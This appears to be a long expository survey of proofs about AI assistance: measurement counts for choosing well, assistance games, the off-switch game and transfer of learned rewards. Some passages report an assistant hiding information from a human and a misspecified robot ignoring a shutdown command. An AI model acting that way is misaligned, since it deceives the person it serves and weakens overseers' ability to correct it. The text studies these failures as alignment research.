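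The distinction depends on how the designer describes the problem. The designer could treat "the inspector has been deceived" as a state instead of a feature of an action, which would increase the number of states. Either way, a reward built from ten known features needs at most ten measurements. The large counts come from letting every state or action have a value unrelated to the others.

### Interviews and subway lines

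Bennouna and colleagues illustrate the theorem with an employer who must fill 20 posts from 100 candidates. The employer knows each candidate's grades and years of experience and roughly how much each of these is worth, but a candidate's true value can differ from the resulting estimate by up to some margin. Interviewing a candidate reveals their exact value. The employer must decide whom to interview before interviewing anyone, and wants the fewest interviews that guarantee the best possible set of hires.

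When the only rule was the cap of 20 hires, the employer needed 8, 24, 31 and 52 interviews as the margin of error grew. The strongest candidates would be hired and the weakest rejected whatever their interviews revealed, so the employer interviewed only those in the middle. When Bennouna and colleagues added a limit of eight hires from each of several seniority groups, the employer needed 8, 28, 43 and 70 interviews.

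The added caps only remove options, yet choosing from the remaining options required more information at three of the four levels of uncertainty. For example, suppose an employer has two posts to fill, and Ann and Bea are both certain to be better than Carl. The employer can hire Ann and Bea without interviewing anyone, because that pair is best whatever the interviews would reveal. If a new rule forbids hiring both, the employer has to find out which of them is better.

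The interview counts can be higher than d* because each interview measures only one person. The comparison between Ann and Bea is a single measurement, so d* is 1, but the employer needs two interviews to make it. When each available question covers one component, the number of questions can be well above d*.

The 2026 paper adds the example of a city planning the cheapest subway route between two points. Engineers can survey the cost of any street section, but the city must commission all the surveys at the start. On the street map of a real American neighbourhood, with cost estimates accurate to within 7%, the sections to survey formed a loop made up of the likely best route and one plausible alternative. When estimates could be off by 99%, the city had to survey nearly every section, with exceptions including streets that no route could use and streets that every route had to use. As in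 the timetable example, a cost shared by all the options doesn't affect which one is best.

### Finding the measurements that matter

A small d* is of little use if the assistant cannot identify the measurements. Bennouna and colleagues give an algorithm that finds them one at a time by searching for a reachable optimum that differs from the earlier ones in a new direction. Each search is a mixed-integer program, which software can often solve at moderate size but which can become impractical to solve as it grows. They left open whether a reliably fast method exists.

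Ye and colleagues show that there is almost certainly no fast method for computing d* in every case. The problem is *NP-hard*, so such a method would also give fast solutions to thousands of famous problems for which nobody has found one. Their proof uses road networks where a limited budget can lengthen some of the roads. It is hard to tell whether any permitted set of changes would put a particular road on a shortest route, and a method for computing d* could be used to answer that question. They also prove a related hardness result for checking whether the assistant can choose correctly with no measurements, which is the simplest check.

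These are worst-case results, and the networks in the d* proof are highly degenerate, meaning that many constraints meet at the same corner. Ye and colleagues leave open whether computing d* is still hard without degeneracy. They relax the goal in two steps.

The first step is to require only enough measurements to choose for one person, rather than for everyone in the prior set. Suppose a traveller can take a train or one of two flights, and the assistant knows that the flights differ by less than 10 in value to her. If any of the three could be best, d* is 2. But if the assistant learns from one measurement that the first flight is worth 50 less to her than the train, the second must be worth at least 40 less, so the train is best and no second measurement is needed.

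To find such measurements, the algorithm takes some weights that fit the answers so far and finds the best option for them. It then looks for other weights that also fit the answers but make a neighbouring option better. If there are none, it stops. Otherwise it moves in a straight line from the first weights towards the second and measures the difference between the two options that tie at the first boundary it crosses. Measuring some other difference on which the two sets of weights disagree could waste a question, because no plausible weights might be able to reach the corresponding boundary while the original option is still best. Using the first boundary makes every question relevant and independent of the earlier ones, so the algorithm never asks more than d* questions. It runs quickly for common kinds of prior set, provided the option set is not degenerate.

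The second step is to learn one questionnaire for a whole population. The algorithm goes through a sample of n people and adds questions only when the existing ones fail to settle somebody's choice. Since every added question is independent and relevant, at most d* people can ever trigger an addition. If T is the number who did, then with probability at least 1 − δ the chance that the questionnaire fails for a new person from the same population is at most

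(4/n) × (6T + ln(e/δ))

which is of the order of d*/n. The assistant can count T as it goes, so it can use this guarantee without ever computing d*.

With T = 7 and 95% confidence, the guarantee requires data from about 18,400 people to bring the bound on the failure rate down to 1%. Ye and colleagues also construct problems where their procedure's failure rate cannot fall much below the order of d*/n. In those problems, each of several rare types of person needs a question that nobody else needs, and nothing leads the procedure to include that question until its data include someone of that type. So the people a learned questionnaire fails may be those with unusual values.

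Ye and colleagues tested the approach on a simulated five-by-five road grid with 40 segments and 70 possible routes. Most segments had such high costs that every shortest route stayed within a corridor of low-cost segments, which reduced d* to 7. The number of learned directions quickly settled near seven. A model that predicted costs only in those directions chose better routes than one that predicted all 40 costs from the same amount of data. Because the researchers built the corridor into the problem, the experiment shows that the method can find a small d* where one exists, but it isn't evidence that small values are common.

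### Beyond exact answers and linear values

The theorem assumes that people can state exact values, which they can't. Ye and colleagues list noisy measurements as an open problem for their algorithms, and expect that a solution would have to limit how often people's weights fall close to a boundary. In their 2026 paper, Bennouna and colleagues define one version of sufficiency that requires only a choice within ε of the best, and another in which the answers are random. Both are proposals for future work, and no theorem yet shows how many measurements they would save.

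The assistant must also know exactly what its options are. In a Markov decision process, this includes knowing the dynamics, which determine the possible visit frequencies. Bennouna and colleagues also leave open the case where the assistant is uncertain about its options. The list of features must be complete, as with the value of information.

Linearity is a serious restriction for human values. A second swimming lesson in one day may be worth less than the first, and the holiday in the previous section was worth something only to a person with both of two particular tastes. A designer can often restore linearity by adding a feature for each combination that matters, but the maximum number of measurements then rises with the number of combinations. Ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 possible outcomes, and if the features can interact in any way, each outcome can have its own value. An assistant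 that could bring about any of these outcomes, and knew nothing beforehand about how the person ranked them, would need 1,023 measurements instead of ten.

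## Proofs about learning while helping in assistance games

In the proofs so far, the assistant finishes learning before it chooses. Most helpers instead learn while they work, partly by watching the person they help, and many questions that could have mattered never come up. An *assistance game* is a mathematical model of this kind of help.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the game and call it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning means inferring people's reward functions from their behaviour. In the game, a human and a robot act in the same Markov decision process. The reward function depends on a parameter θ, which the human knows and the robot doesn't, although both start with the same prior belief about it. In each round, both players see the current state, choose an action, and then see what the other did. The two actions together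 determine the reward and the chances of each next state. Both players receive the same reward, so the robot has no interests of its own. For example, a robot that sees its owner reach for coffee every morning should learn to bring her coffee rather than to want coffee itself.

### One planner instead of two

Planning for two players who know different things is usually much harder than planning for one. Assistance games avoid much of this difficulty because θ is the only thing one player knows and the other doesn't. A coordinator who sees everything that both players see, but doesn't know θ, could plan for both of them. Before each round, the coordinator would tell the robot what to do and give the human a rule that lists one action for each possible θ. The human would take the action listed for her own θ, and the coordinator would update its belief about θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues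 prove that this coordinator can earn as much reward as any pair of policies in the original game. The players therefore lose nothing if the robot remembers only the current state and its belief about θ.

The single planner's problem can still be very large. With three human actions and 16 possible values of θ, the planner has 3¹⁶ rules, or about 43 million, to consider in each round.

The reduction also makes clear which beliefs are worth having. If b(θ) is the probability the robot gives to θ, the best achievable total is

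V(b) = max over plans π of Σ b(θ) × V(π, θ)

where π is a joint plan for the remaining rounds and V(π, θ) is what it earns if the parameter is θ. The game has no separate reward for knowledge, so, as with the flight and the train, an answer that would leave the plan unchanged is worth nothing to the robot.

Once the robot is working alone and can learn nothing more, it can replace its whole belief with the average reward function. Suppose that in the paperclip game the human makes two staples when θ is below one third, one of each in the middle third, and two paperclips otherwise. A robot that started with no idea about θ and sees two staples now considers every value up to one third equally likely, so it should act as if θ were one sixth, the average of those values.

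### Why the human should teach

A person who knows that a robot is learning from her should sometimes do the task slightly worse than she would alone. Take θ = 0.49 in the paperclip game. Acting alone, the human would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1. A robot that sees two staples and assumes she is doing her best would conclude that θ could be anything below one half, and would make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, and the robot understands why, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. Her own output is worth 0.02 less, but the robot's is worth 4.1 more.

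Two staples followed by 90 more are worth 92(1 − θ), and one of each followed by the mixture is worth 51. These tie at θ = 41/92, or about 0.446, and by symmetry the other tie is at 51/92, or about 0.554. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the human does best by making one of each when θ is between these two points. The robot's own choice changes at 0.444 and 0.556, so from the human's small demonstration it learns almost exactly which of its three intervals θ is in, and nothing else about θ. If all values of θ are equally likely, the average gain from teaching is only about 0.27 on a total of 69, because a human who acts as if alone misleads the robot only when θ is near the middle.

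The robot can also set up situations from which it will learn more. In *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*, Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis (2022) have the robot commit to its policy first, for example by deciding which doors in a maze to unlock. The human then takes her best route through that maze, and a different layout may reveal something new about where she wants to go. They show that the robot can learn the reward function efficiently when its policies have a large effect on what happens next. So a more powerful assistant may learn a person's values more easily, even if more of those values affect its choices.

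### How often a helper guesses wrong

An earlier and simpler model gives a limit on how much a helper loses by not knowing what someone wants. In *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) study a person with one goal from a finite list, such as a dish to cook or a folder to open. The assistant sees the state of the world and everything the person does, but not the goal. The model treats the person's behaviour as a fixed part of the environment, so she never adapts it to teach the assistant.

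Computing the best assistant in this model is PSPACE-complete, which almost certainly puts it beyond any fast method. Fern and colleagues therefore prove their guarantee for a narrower class of problems with four conditions:

- Each action the person can take has one matching piece of help, such as opening the door she is about to walk through.
- The assistant earns one point when the person takes the action that its help matches, and there are no other rewards or costs.
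- The person can pursue her goal competently without help, and always accepts help that suits it.
- Help doesn't affect where her actions lead, so the wrong help does no harm.

An assistant that knew the goal would never have its help rejected, so regret here is the number of rejections. Fern and colleagues analyse a simple rule that doesn't look ahead. The assistant keeps a list of the goals consistent with everything the person has done, weights each goal by its prior probability, and offers the help that suits the goals with the largest total weight.

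Every rejection removes at least half of the remaining weight. If the rejected help suited at least half of it, all those goals drop out. If it suited less than half, then the action the person took instead suits no more than that, because the assistant had offered the help with the most weight behind it, and only goals that suit her action stay on the list. After n rejections, the goals still on the list have a total prior probability of at most 1/2ⁿ. The true goal g is always among them, so

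number of rejections ≤ log₂(1 / P(g))

and averaging over goals gives the entropy of the goal distribution as a ceiling on the expected number of rejections.

With 16 equally likely goals, the expected number of rejections is at most four, however long the task lasts. No other assistant could do much better on every such problem. Fern and colleagues describe a task that branches in two at each of four steps, with one goal at the end of each path. Any assistant has an even chance of being wrong at each step, so it averages two rejections. It is an open problem whether the worst-case limit is closer to two or to four.

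If the person has one favourite goal with probability one half, and the other 15 share the rest equally, the expected number of rejections falls to at most 2.95. Someone who wants the favourite has to reject help at most once, while someone with one of the rarer goals may still have to reject it four times.

This bound doesn't depend on the number of ways to help. With a million possible goals, there would be at most 19 rejections, which is encouraging for the view that an assistant can do a great deal with a partial value model. But the third condition matters a lot for a very capable assistant. The assistant learns from every rejection because the person corrects each mistake by taking the right action herself. She may not be able to do that for a step she couldn't have done herself, such as one in designing a drug or restructuring her company. The fourth condition is also much less plausible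 for such work than for opening doors.

### Questions that can wait

Rohin Shah and colleagues argue in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020) that combining learning with action lets an assistant ask fewer questions. They compare assistance with a two-stage approach, in which the system first learns a reward function from feedback and then acts on it. In one example, a robot has to bake a pie for someone who is busy elsewhere, without knowing whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry. All three pies need dough, so the robot makes the dough, then waits to ask about the filling. If she might not be free before dinner, the robot can guess the filling once time runs out.

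An assistant can usefully make the dough before it learns which filling the person wants, but if it adds a filling too early, the answer will come too late to help. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) formalizes this trade-off in a *delayed specification* game, where the assistant can learn nothing about the true reward function until it is revealed at a known time. The best policy balances the reward the assistant expects before that time against how well it will be able to do afterward under each reward function the person might have.

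In another version of the kitchen, the robot knows that the person wants apples, but the apples may have worms. It doesn't know whether she would want wormy apples in the compost or the rubbish bin. The answer matters only if there are worms, so the robot should wait to ask until it finds some.

Suppose there is a one in five chance of worms, the two bins are equally likely to be right, using the wrong bin loses 10 points, and asking loses 2. Guessing after finding worms loses 5 points on average. Asking at the start therefore saves an average of 0.2 × 5 = 1 point but loses 2, so it isn't worth including the question in a questionnaire at the start. Asking only after finding worms has an expected gain of 0.2 × (5 − 2) = 0.6 points. A robot that waits to ask does better than one that always asks or never asks, and in four kitchens out of five it never learns the person's preference about compost.

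This saves questions in a different way from the linear theorem, where the assistant had to choose them in advance. Here it needs answers only for situations that arise. Waiting to ask works only if the person is available later and the assistant hasn't already done something it can't undo. An assistant that makes thousands of decisions an hour may also need more answers than anyone can give.

### When each side sees only part of the world

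The assistant and the human in these games normally see the whole state of the world. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) drop this assumption and ask whether an assistant that fully shares the human's goals would ever hide information from her. They define an action as interfering with her observations if another action would have the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward, but give her a strictly more informative signal in Blackwell's sense. They find three reasons an assistant might choose the interfering action.

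The assistant may know something the human doesn't and have no better way to tell her than through its choice of which observations to block. This can happen even when both players act optimally. It seems to contradict the result that free information never hurts, but Emmons and colleagues resolve this by looking at whole policies instead of single actions. They prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant's policy as a whole doesn't interfere with observations, though the human may have to communicate in an unnatural way to achieve this.

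The assistant may also hide information to find out what the human values. Suppose a traveller must choose between a hotel with a sea view and a much cheaper one without. If she sees the prices, she'll take the cheaper one however much she likes the sea, and the assistant learns little. If the assistant hides the prices, her choice reveals whether she cares about the view, which may help with later bookings. Emmons and colleagues show that this incentive can arise when the human chooses by immediate reward alone. It disappears if she plays optimally or can state her preferences, for example if the assistant can ask the traveller whether she cares about the view.

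The third reason is that people make mistakes. Suppose option A is better than option B by either 1 or 9, with equal probability, and the person follows the noisy-choice model described earlier with β = 1. If the assistant tells her the exact difference, she picks B about 13% of the time. If it doesn't, she acts on the average difference of 5 and picks B less than 1% of the time. An assistant trying to minimise her regret would keep the information from her.

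### Guarantees over many rounds

Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, study a human and an assistant who must learn to cooperate over T rounds. In each round the human has a preference, possibly a new one, and takes an action. The assistant sees the action but not the preference, and responds. Both then see the reward. Under a good pair of policies, the human's actions serve partly as signals, but the two players don't start with an agreed meaning for each action.

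Their measure of success is *assistance regret*:

α × (reward of the best fixed pair of policies in hindsight) − (reward actually earned)

With α = 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, they give algorithms for both players whose regret grows no faster than T^(3/4), apart from logarithmic factors. The average regret per round therefore shrinks towards zero, and in the long run the pair earns at least about 63% of what the best fixed policies would have earned. If the players agree beforehand on how to translate sequences of human actions into assistant policies, the regret bound improves to √T.

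They also prove that no fast algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage, unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. This is because a human with k available actions can prompt at most k different responses, so finding the best policies means choosing k responses that together suit as many of her preferences as possible, which is a well-known hard problem. The same limit means the assistant never has to distinguish more than k cases in any round, however many things it can do.

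These bounds also allow for slower learning when the assistant has more actions to choose from. With ten times as many actions, the T^(3/4) guarantee requires roughly 1,000 times as many rounds to ensure the same average shortfall. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues warn that the bound may grow faster with the number of actions than it needs to, so it isn't evidence that a powerful assistant must learn this slowly.

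The sequence of preferences can be arbitrary, but it must not depend on what the players do. If an adversary can choose each preference in response to earlier play, there are games with three preferences and two human actions in which every learning algorithm has regret of at least T/6. People's preferences do change in response to the help they get, though usually not in the most damaging way.

### What the human has to be like

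Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove results about the best that two players could do if they coordinated perfectly before the human learned θ, but acknowledge that nobody can program both players in reality. The 2026 algorithms relax this assumption, but the human still has to follow one of them by planning for both players and then carrying out her half.

Even the assumption that people know what they want can fail. In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) study a human who learns which options she likes only by trying them. If she nearly always suggests the best option, the robot can do well by choosing the one she has suggested most often. A later review by one of the study's authors, *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*, attributes all the difficulty to the human still learning her own preferences. *More Than Irrational*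 (2025) considers people with biased beliefs and limited memories, whose assistant must choose which past observation to remind them of. Planning is hard for standard methods because there are so many possible reminders and beliefs.

In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues name accurate modelling of human behaviour as one of the two difficulties in scaling up assistance games. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) presents a method that avoids inferring intentions. A later section covers both papers.

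### When the true reward is missing from the prior

Fern and colleagues show that if the assistant gives the true goal a prior probability of q, the person rejects its help at most log₂(1/q) times. If q is one in a thousand, the person rejects help at most nine times. If q is zero, the bound is infinite, and only the length of the task limits the number of rejections.

The consequences can be worse when the assistant could do harm and the person tries to stop it. *The Off-Switch Game*, a 2017 paper by the team behind the original assistance game, analyses a robot that can carry out a plan or let the human veto it first. If the plan is worth u to her, and switching the robot off is worth 0, a perfectly rational human allows the plan only when u is positive. Letting her decide is therefore worth

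E[ max(u, 0) ] − max(E[u], 0)

more than acting without her. This is the value of perfect information for a choice between going ahead and stopping. It is positive only if the robot thinks she might go either way.

Ryan Carey objects in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) that this incentive depends on the robot's model being right. He constructs cases in which an error in the robot's set of possible reward functions removes its reason to obey a shutdown command. Suppose a gardening robot believes that clearing a flowerbed is worth either 2 or 6 to its owner. Her late father planted the bed, so clearing it is actually worth −20 to her, but the robot's model doesn't include that kind of attachment. The robot therefore sees no value in giving her a veto, and would clear the bed without asking if that saved even a little time. If she shouts at it to stop, it can explain this only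 as a mistake, because under every hypothesis it considers, clearing the bed benefits her.

One reply is to widen the prior. If the robot gives a probability of 1% to the plan being worth −20 for some reason it hasn't thought of, a veto becomes worth 0.2, so the robot will wait if waiting loses less than that. The incentive is proportional to both the probability and the size of the possible harm, so this works best for the decisions with most at stake. But somebody still has to choose the probability, and if it's far too low the robot will go ahead. The robot could also notice when no hypothesis fits the person's behaviour, as Bobu and colleagues propose, though it won't always do so.

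Carey favours making shutdown depend on less than the entire prior and reward model, for example on one small component that engineers can verify. A robot that always obeys will also obey mistaken orders. Smitha Milli and colleagues proved in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) that when people aren't perfectly rational, a robot that infers their preferences can always do better than one that follows their literal orders. They also found that this advantage can shrink when the robot has the wrong list of features, and they suggest that robots should err on the side of obedience.

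## Proofs about reusing learned rewards in a changed environment

An assistant will often have to act somewhere other than where it learned what a person wants. The controls, roads or office rules may be different there, while she still cares about the same things. A record of what she did is useful only where actions have the same effects, but her reward function might still apply where the effects differ. This is part of the appeal of inferring it through inverse reinforcement learning. Researchers call a learned reward *transferable* if it still applies after the effects of actions change.

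Suppose a woman uses a powered wheelchair with two buttons. From the hall, the right button takes her to the garden and the left one takes her to the laundry room, and she nearly always presses the right one. The assistant could conclude that she likes the garden, or that she likes pressing the right button. Both conclusions fit everything she does, and the difference matters only if someone rewires the chair so that the buttons take her to different places.

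### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a way to change a reward function a great deal without changing which policy is best. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and replace the reward r with

r′(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount on later rewards, s′ is the next state, and E is the average over the states that action a might lead to. This is *potential-based shaping*. The additions cancel over a whole trip. The first step adds γΦ(s₁), and the second step, which counts for γ times as much, subtracts it again. The same happens at every later step, so only −Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting state. Every policy's total therefore shifts by the same amount.

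In the wheelchair example, suppose being in the garden is worth 10 and everything else is worth nothing, with γ = 0.9 and the trip ending in whichever room she enters. If Φ is 10 for the garden and 0 elsewhere, the shaped reward is 0.9 × 10 = 9 for pressing right in the hall and 10 − 10 = 0 for being in the garden. Pressing right in the hall is worth 9 in total under both reward functions, but shaping has moved the reward from the garden to the button. Φ has one free number per state, which is why the earlier count of measurements for a Markov decision process subtracted |S|.

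Noise in the person's choices doesn't remove this freedom. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a 2021 result by Haoyang Cao, Samuel Cohen and Lukasz Szpruch about people who favour better actions with some noise. If such a person takes action a in state s with probability π(a|s), then for any function v whatsoever the reward

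r(s,a) = (1/β) log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

explains her behaviour perfectly. With v set to zero, only (1/β) log π(a|s) is left, which depends on nothing except how often she takes each action. At β = 0.3 the woman in the wheelchair presses right about 94% of the time, and this formula gives −0.2 for pressing right and −9.2 for pressing left. An assistant that learned this reward would have copied her habits and written them down as values.

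A person who never made mistakes would reveal even less about her values, because she would press right every time whether the garden was worth 10 to her or 0.1. Her behaviour would also be consistent with valuing everything equally, since every choice would then be equally good.

### Swapping left and right

Now suppose the woman gets a new chair with the buttons reversed, and the assistant knows about the reversal.

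| Learned reward | Original chair | Reversed chair |
|---|---|---|
| 10 for being in the garden | presses right, reaches the garden | presses left, reaches the garden |
| 9 for pressing right in the hall | presses right, reaches the garden | presses right, reaches the laundry room |

If she does want the garden, the assistant with the second reward now loses 9 on every trip, the largest loss possible here, even though its model of the new chair is correct. Watching her for longer in the old chair would not have helped, because the two rewards predict the same button presses there.

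A designer could rule out the second reward by allowing only rewards for outcomes. That works in this example, but it is an assumption about what the woman values. If pressing the left button hurts her wrist, some of the reward belongs to the button, and an assistant that can consider only rooms cannot learn this.

### Watching someone in several environments

The assistant can also observe the person in more than one environment. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) determined how much this can reveal about her rewards when they depend on states. They call two reward functions *behaviourally equivalent* if they produce the same best policies in every environment with those states, whatever the actions, dynamics and discount. Adding a constant to every state's reward, or multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number, gives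 an equivalent function. No experiment can remove this ambiguity, but the assistant doesn't need to remove it, because equivalent functions have the same best policies. All other ambiguity arises because the environments observed so far don't distinguish between reward functions that would lead to different behaviour elsewhere.

Amin and Singh first imagine an experimenter who can set the dynamics at will and see what the person would do in every state. With 128 states, the experimenter can divide them into 64 pairs and let the person either stay in one state of a pair or move to the other. The person's choices leave at most 64 candidates for the best state, and seven experiments of this kind leave only one. Another seven identify the worst. In each remaining state, the experimenter then offers a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best state and the worst. By adjusting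 the odds, the experimenter can halve the range in which each state's value could lie, so seven more experiments give each value to within 1/128 of the full range. Each experiment tests all the states at once, so 21 are enough. In general, the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states and of the precision required.

Amin and Singh consider such an experimenter unrealistic, so they also study one who can only choose from a fixed list of environments. Their method repeatedly picks the environment guaranteed to rule out the most reward functions. It needs at most a logarithmic factor more experiments than the best possible strategy. They tested it on a simulated animal in a ten-by-ten maze, where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing, and the experimenter could only add or remove walls. When the experimenter used a single maze, even the best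 of 1,300 combinations of maze and method misjudged some square by more than 5. Changing the walls can help distinguish between explanations that fit the animal's behavior equally well in one maze. For example, an animal that always walks to square x might pass through square y because y is also rewarding or because it is on the way. If a wall makes x much farther away than y, where the animal goes can show which explanation is right.

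### Learning from surprises

People rarely let an assistant change their lives to run experiments. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) study an assistant that does not choose its tasks. The assistant knows each task's goal, such as parking the car, but the person also brings the same unstated concerns to every task, such as courtesy to other drivers. The assistant proposes a policy, and if it is noticeably worse than the person's own, she shows the assistant hers.

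Two versions of her unstated concerns are equivalent in all such tasks only if they differ by an added constant. Doubling them is no longer harmless, because the value of the parking goal is fixed and a doubled concern for courtesy would change how she trades courtesy against parking.

The assistant keeps a region of possible weights, shaped like a stretched ball, and acts on the weights at its centre. When the person shows it a better policy, her true weights must lie on the side of the centre where that policy scores higher. The assistant cuts the region in half there and fits a smaller one around the half that remains. With ten value features, every surprise shrinks the region's volume by at least 4%. The total number of surprises is therefore at most of the order of

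d² log(d/ε)

where d is the number of features and ε is the loss she will tolerate. Neither the number of tasks nor the number of available policies appears in this bound. An assistant could face new situations for years and surprise her only a limited number of times, provided that her concerns really do depend on the d features it knows about.

Only flaws that the person notices count as surprises. Amin and colleagues say that a worse policy arguably isn't a mistake if she doesn't realise it is worse. That is reasonable for parking, but less so for an assistant whose plans are too complicated for her to judge.

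### When two environments are enough

An assistant may not get to choose environments or receive corrections, but it may have watched people with the same values act under different dynamics. Rolland and colleagues give an exact test for whether two such environments reveal the whole reward function, including any rewards for actions. They build a table with a row for every state-action pair and two blocks of columns, one per environment:

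rank [ I − γ₁T₁ | I − γ₂T₂ ] = 2|S| − 1

T₁ and T₂ contain the transition probabilities, and I picks out the current state. Combinations of the columns in each block give the shaping changes that leave behaviour in that environment unaltered. The rank, which is the number of independent columns, can't reach 2|S| because adding a constant to every reward is a shaping change in both environments. The two sets of behaviour identify the reward up to a constant if and only if the rank is 2|S| − 1, because then adding a constant is the only change that leaves behaviour unaltered in both environments.

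Rolland and colleagues drew 100 random pairs of environments with 18 states and five actions, and the condition held every time. It also held for two versions of a 100-square grid that differed in how often the person's moves went in an unintended direction. But two environments with random dynamics differ in every state, while two real environments may differ in only a few.

The assistant often doesn't need to identify the reward fully. If it watches the woman in both wheelchairs, it sees her press right in one and left in the other, and a reward for buttons alone can't explain both. It still doesn't know how much she likes the hall, because neither chair let her stay there. But that doesn't affect which button is best for her, however the two buttons are connected to the two rooms. Rolland and colleagues prove more generally that rewards learned in two environments are safe to use in a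 third exactly when watching someone in the third would reveal nothing further about the reward.

In one of their tests, wind pushed the person around a grid, and its direction changed at random regardless of her actions. The reward function could not be fully identified, but after learning from four environments with different winds, the assistant could act optimally under any other pattern of wind. Another test used a model of a firm deciding how much to invest while its productivity varied by chance. The rank was 552, but full identification required 799. The learned reward was still good enough for a third, much more volatile environment. When Rolland and colleagues specified that the firm's reward depended on three known features, two environments were enough to identify it exactly.

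The wind and the firm's productivity are *exogenous*, meaning that nothing the person does affects them. Rolland and colleagues prove that if a state includes such a variable, no number of environments is enough to identify an unrestricted reward function. A person may like or dislike the north wind, but if she can't influence it, that feeling never affects her choices, because it changes the value of every option by the same amount.

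### Near misses

The rank condition can only hold or fail, not hold to a degree. It also assumes that the assistant knows exactly how often the person takes each action, but in practice the assistant has a limited number of observations. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) constructs a case where the condition holds but the assistant learns the opposite of the truth.

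Their example has two states, and the person prefers one of them. In one environment her actions don't affect which state comes next, and in the other only a single action in a single state slightly shifts the odds. That shift is enough to satisfy the rank condition. But since her choices hardly matter, she makes them almost at random, and a reward function with the sign reversed explains them nearly as well as the true one. If the assistant uses the reversed reward in an environment where actions do control the state, it steers her away from the state she prefers.

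Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore measure how different the two environments are, using an angle θ. Each environment hides certain changes to the reward, and θ is zero if the two hide some of the same changes beyond a constant. It grows as the hidden changes point in more different directions. They prove that if the learned reward explains the behaviour in both environments to within ε̂, the loss in any environment with the same states and actions is at most

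C × ε̂ / sin²(θ/2)

For small angles, dividing the angle by ten multiplies the possible loss by a hundred. C can also be huge, because under the usual model of noisy choice, their value for it grows exponentially with how far ahead the person plans. That value is a worst-case figure, and they leave open how much it could be improved.

They also prove that a reward learned in a single environment carries over approximately to environments whose dynamics are similar enough. In their experiments, the assistant learned from simulated people crossing a grid with a north wind or an east wind. It then had to cross the grid in two new conditions. The first had a south wind. The second had no wind, but each action did what another used to do, as in a larger version of the reversed wheelchair example. The learned reward worked better in both tests when the training winds had been stronger, because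 stronger winds made the two training environments more different.

### No guarantee from a single environment

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion about small changes. They consider the three standard models of behaviour, one of perfect choice and two of noisy choice. The remaining ambiguity about the reward is harmless if the assistant uses the learned reward in the environment where it learned it. Under the noisy models, every reward that fits the behaviour also ranks all policies correctly there. But if the dynamics change in even one state, the best policies under some perfectly fitting rewards are wrong. The disagreement between reward functions, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, can reach 1 however small the change is.

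Suppose a bus is late half the time. One reward function gives a traveller nothing for taking it, and another gives her 1,000 for arriving on time and −1,000 for arriving late. Both average to zero, so they predict the same choices. If the bus becomes late only 49% of the time, the trip is still worth nothing under the first but 20 under the second, which might make it her best option. A reward function learned from her earlier choices could therefore predict the wrong choice now, even if it attaches rewards to outcomes, because she never had a chance to choose between being on time and being late.

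Changing the discount factor has a similar effect. If the assistant learned a shaped reward under γ₁ and uses it under γ₂, the shaping no longer cancels completely and leaves the term (γ₁ − γ₂)E[Φ(s′)]. The potential Φ can be arbitrarily large, so this term can outweigh the true reward even if γ₁ and γ₂ are nearly equal.

This is compatible with the result that a reward carries over to similar dynamics, because the two results rest on different assumptions. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour limit how large rewards can be. If the traveller's reward for any outcome lies between −10 and 10, the more punctual bus can gain at most 0.2 in value. An assistant can thus rely on its learned reward under slightly different dynamics if it knows roughly how much anything could matter to her. Skalse and Abate also prove only that the behaviour an algorithm learns from doesn't guarantee a reward function that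 works. The algorithm may well settle on a moderate one that does.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, ask what an assistant should do when several rewards fit the data. They keep every reward that fits and apply the minimax regret rule to the whole set, measuring regret in the new environment. Most existing methods instead pick one of these rewards and treat it as the true one.

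In the reversed wheelchair, suppose the assistant has narrowed the possibilities to 10 for the garden and 9 for pressing right. Whichever button it presses, it might lose 9. If it tosses a coin, its expected loss is 4.5 in either case, and no other rule guarantees a smaller one. Lazzati and Metelli call this figure the *uninformativeness* of the data for the task. When it is high, the assistant needs more evidence, and here asking the woman one question would be enough. Their framework covers planning under new dynamics, but their algorithm handles only the simpler task of assessing how much better one given policy is than another.

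### Choosing where to watch

If one environment isn't enough, the assistant needs to know which others to observe. This matters because collecting demonstrations often takes more effort than changing the environment. A robotics laboratory, for instance, can easily put a heavier object on the table but needs a skilled operator for every demonstration. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) gives a two-phase method for choosing from a fixed list of environments.

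In the warm-up phase, the assistant observes the person in each environment in turn until it has a rough estimate of her weights. It then calculates how strongly her behaviour in each environment would respond to changes in the weights. The assistant chooses an environment where her behaviour would respond to weights that are still uncertain, requests a demonstration there, updates its estimate and chooses again.

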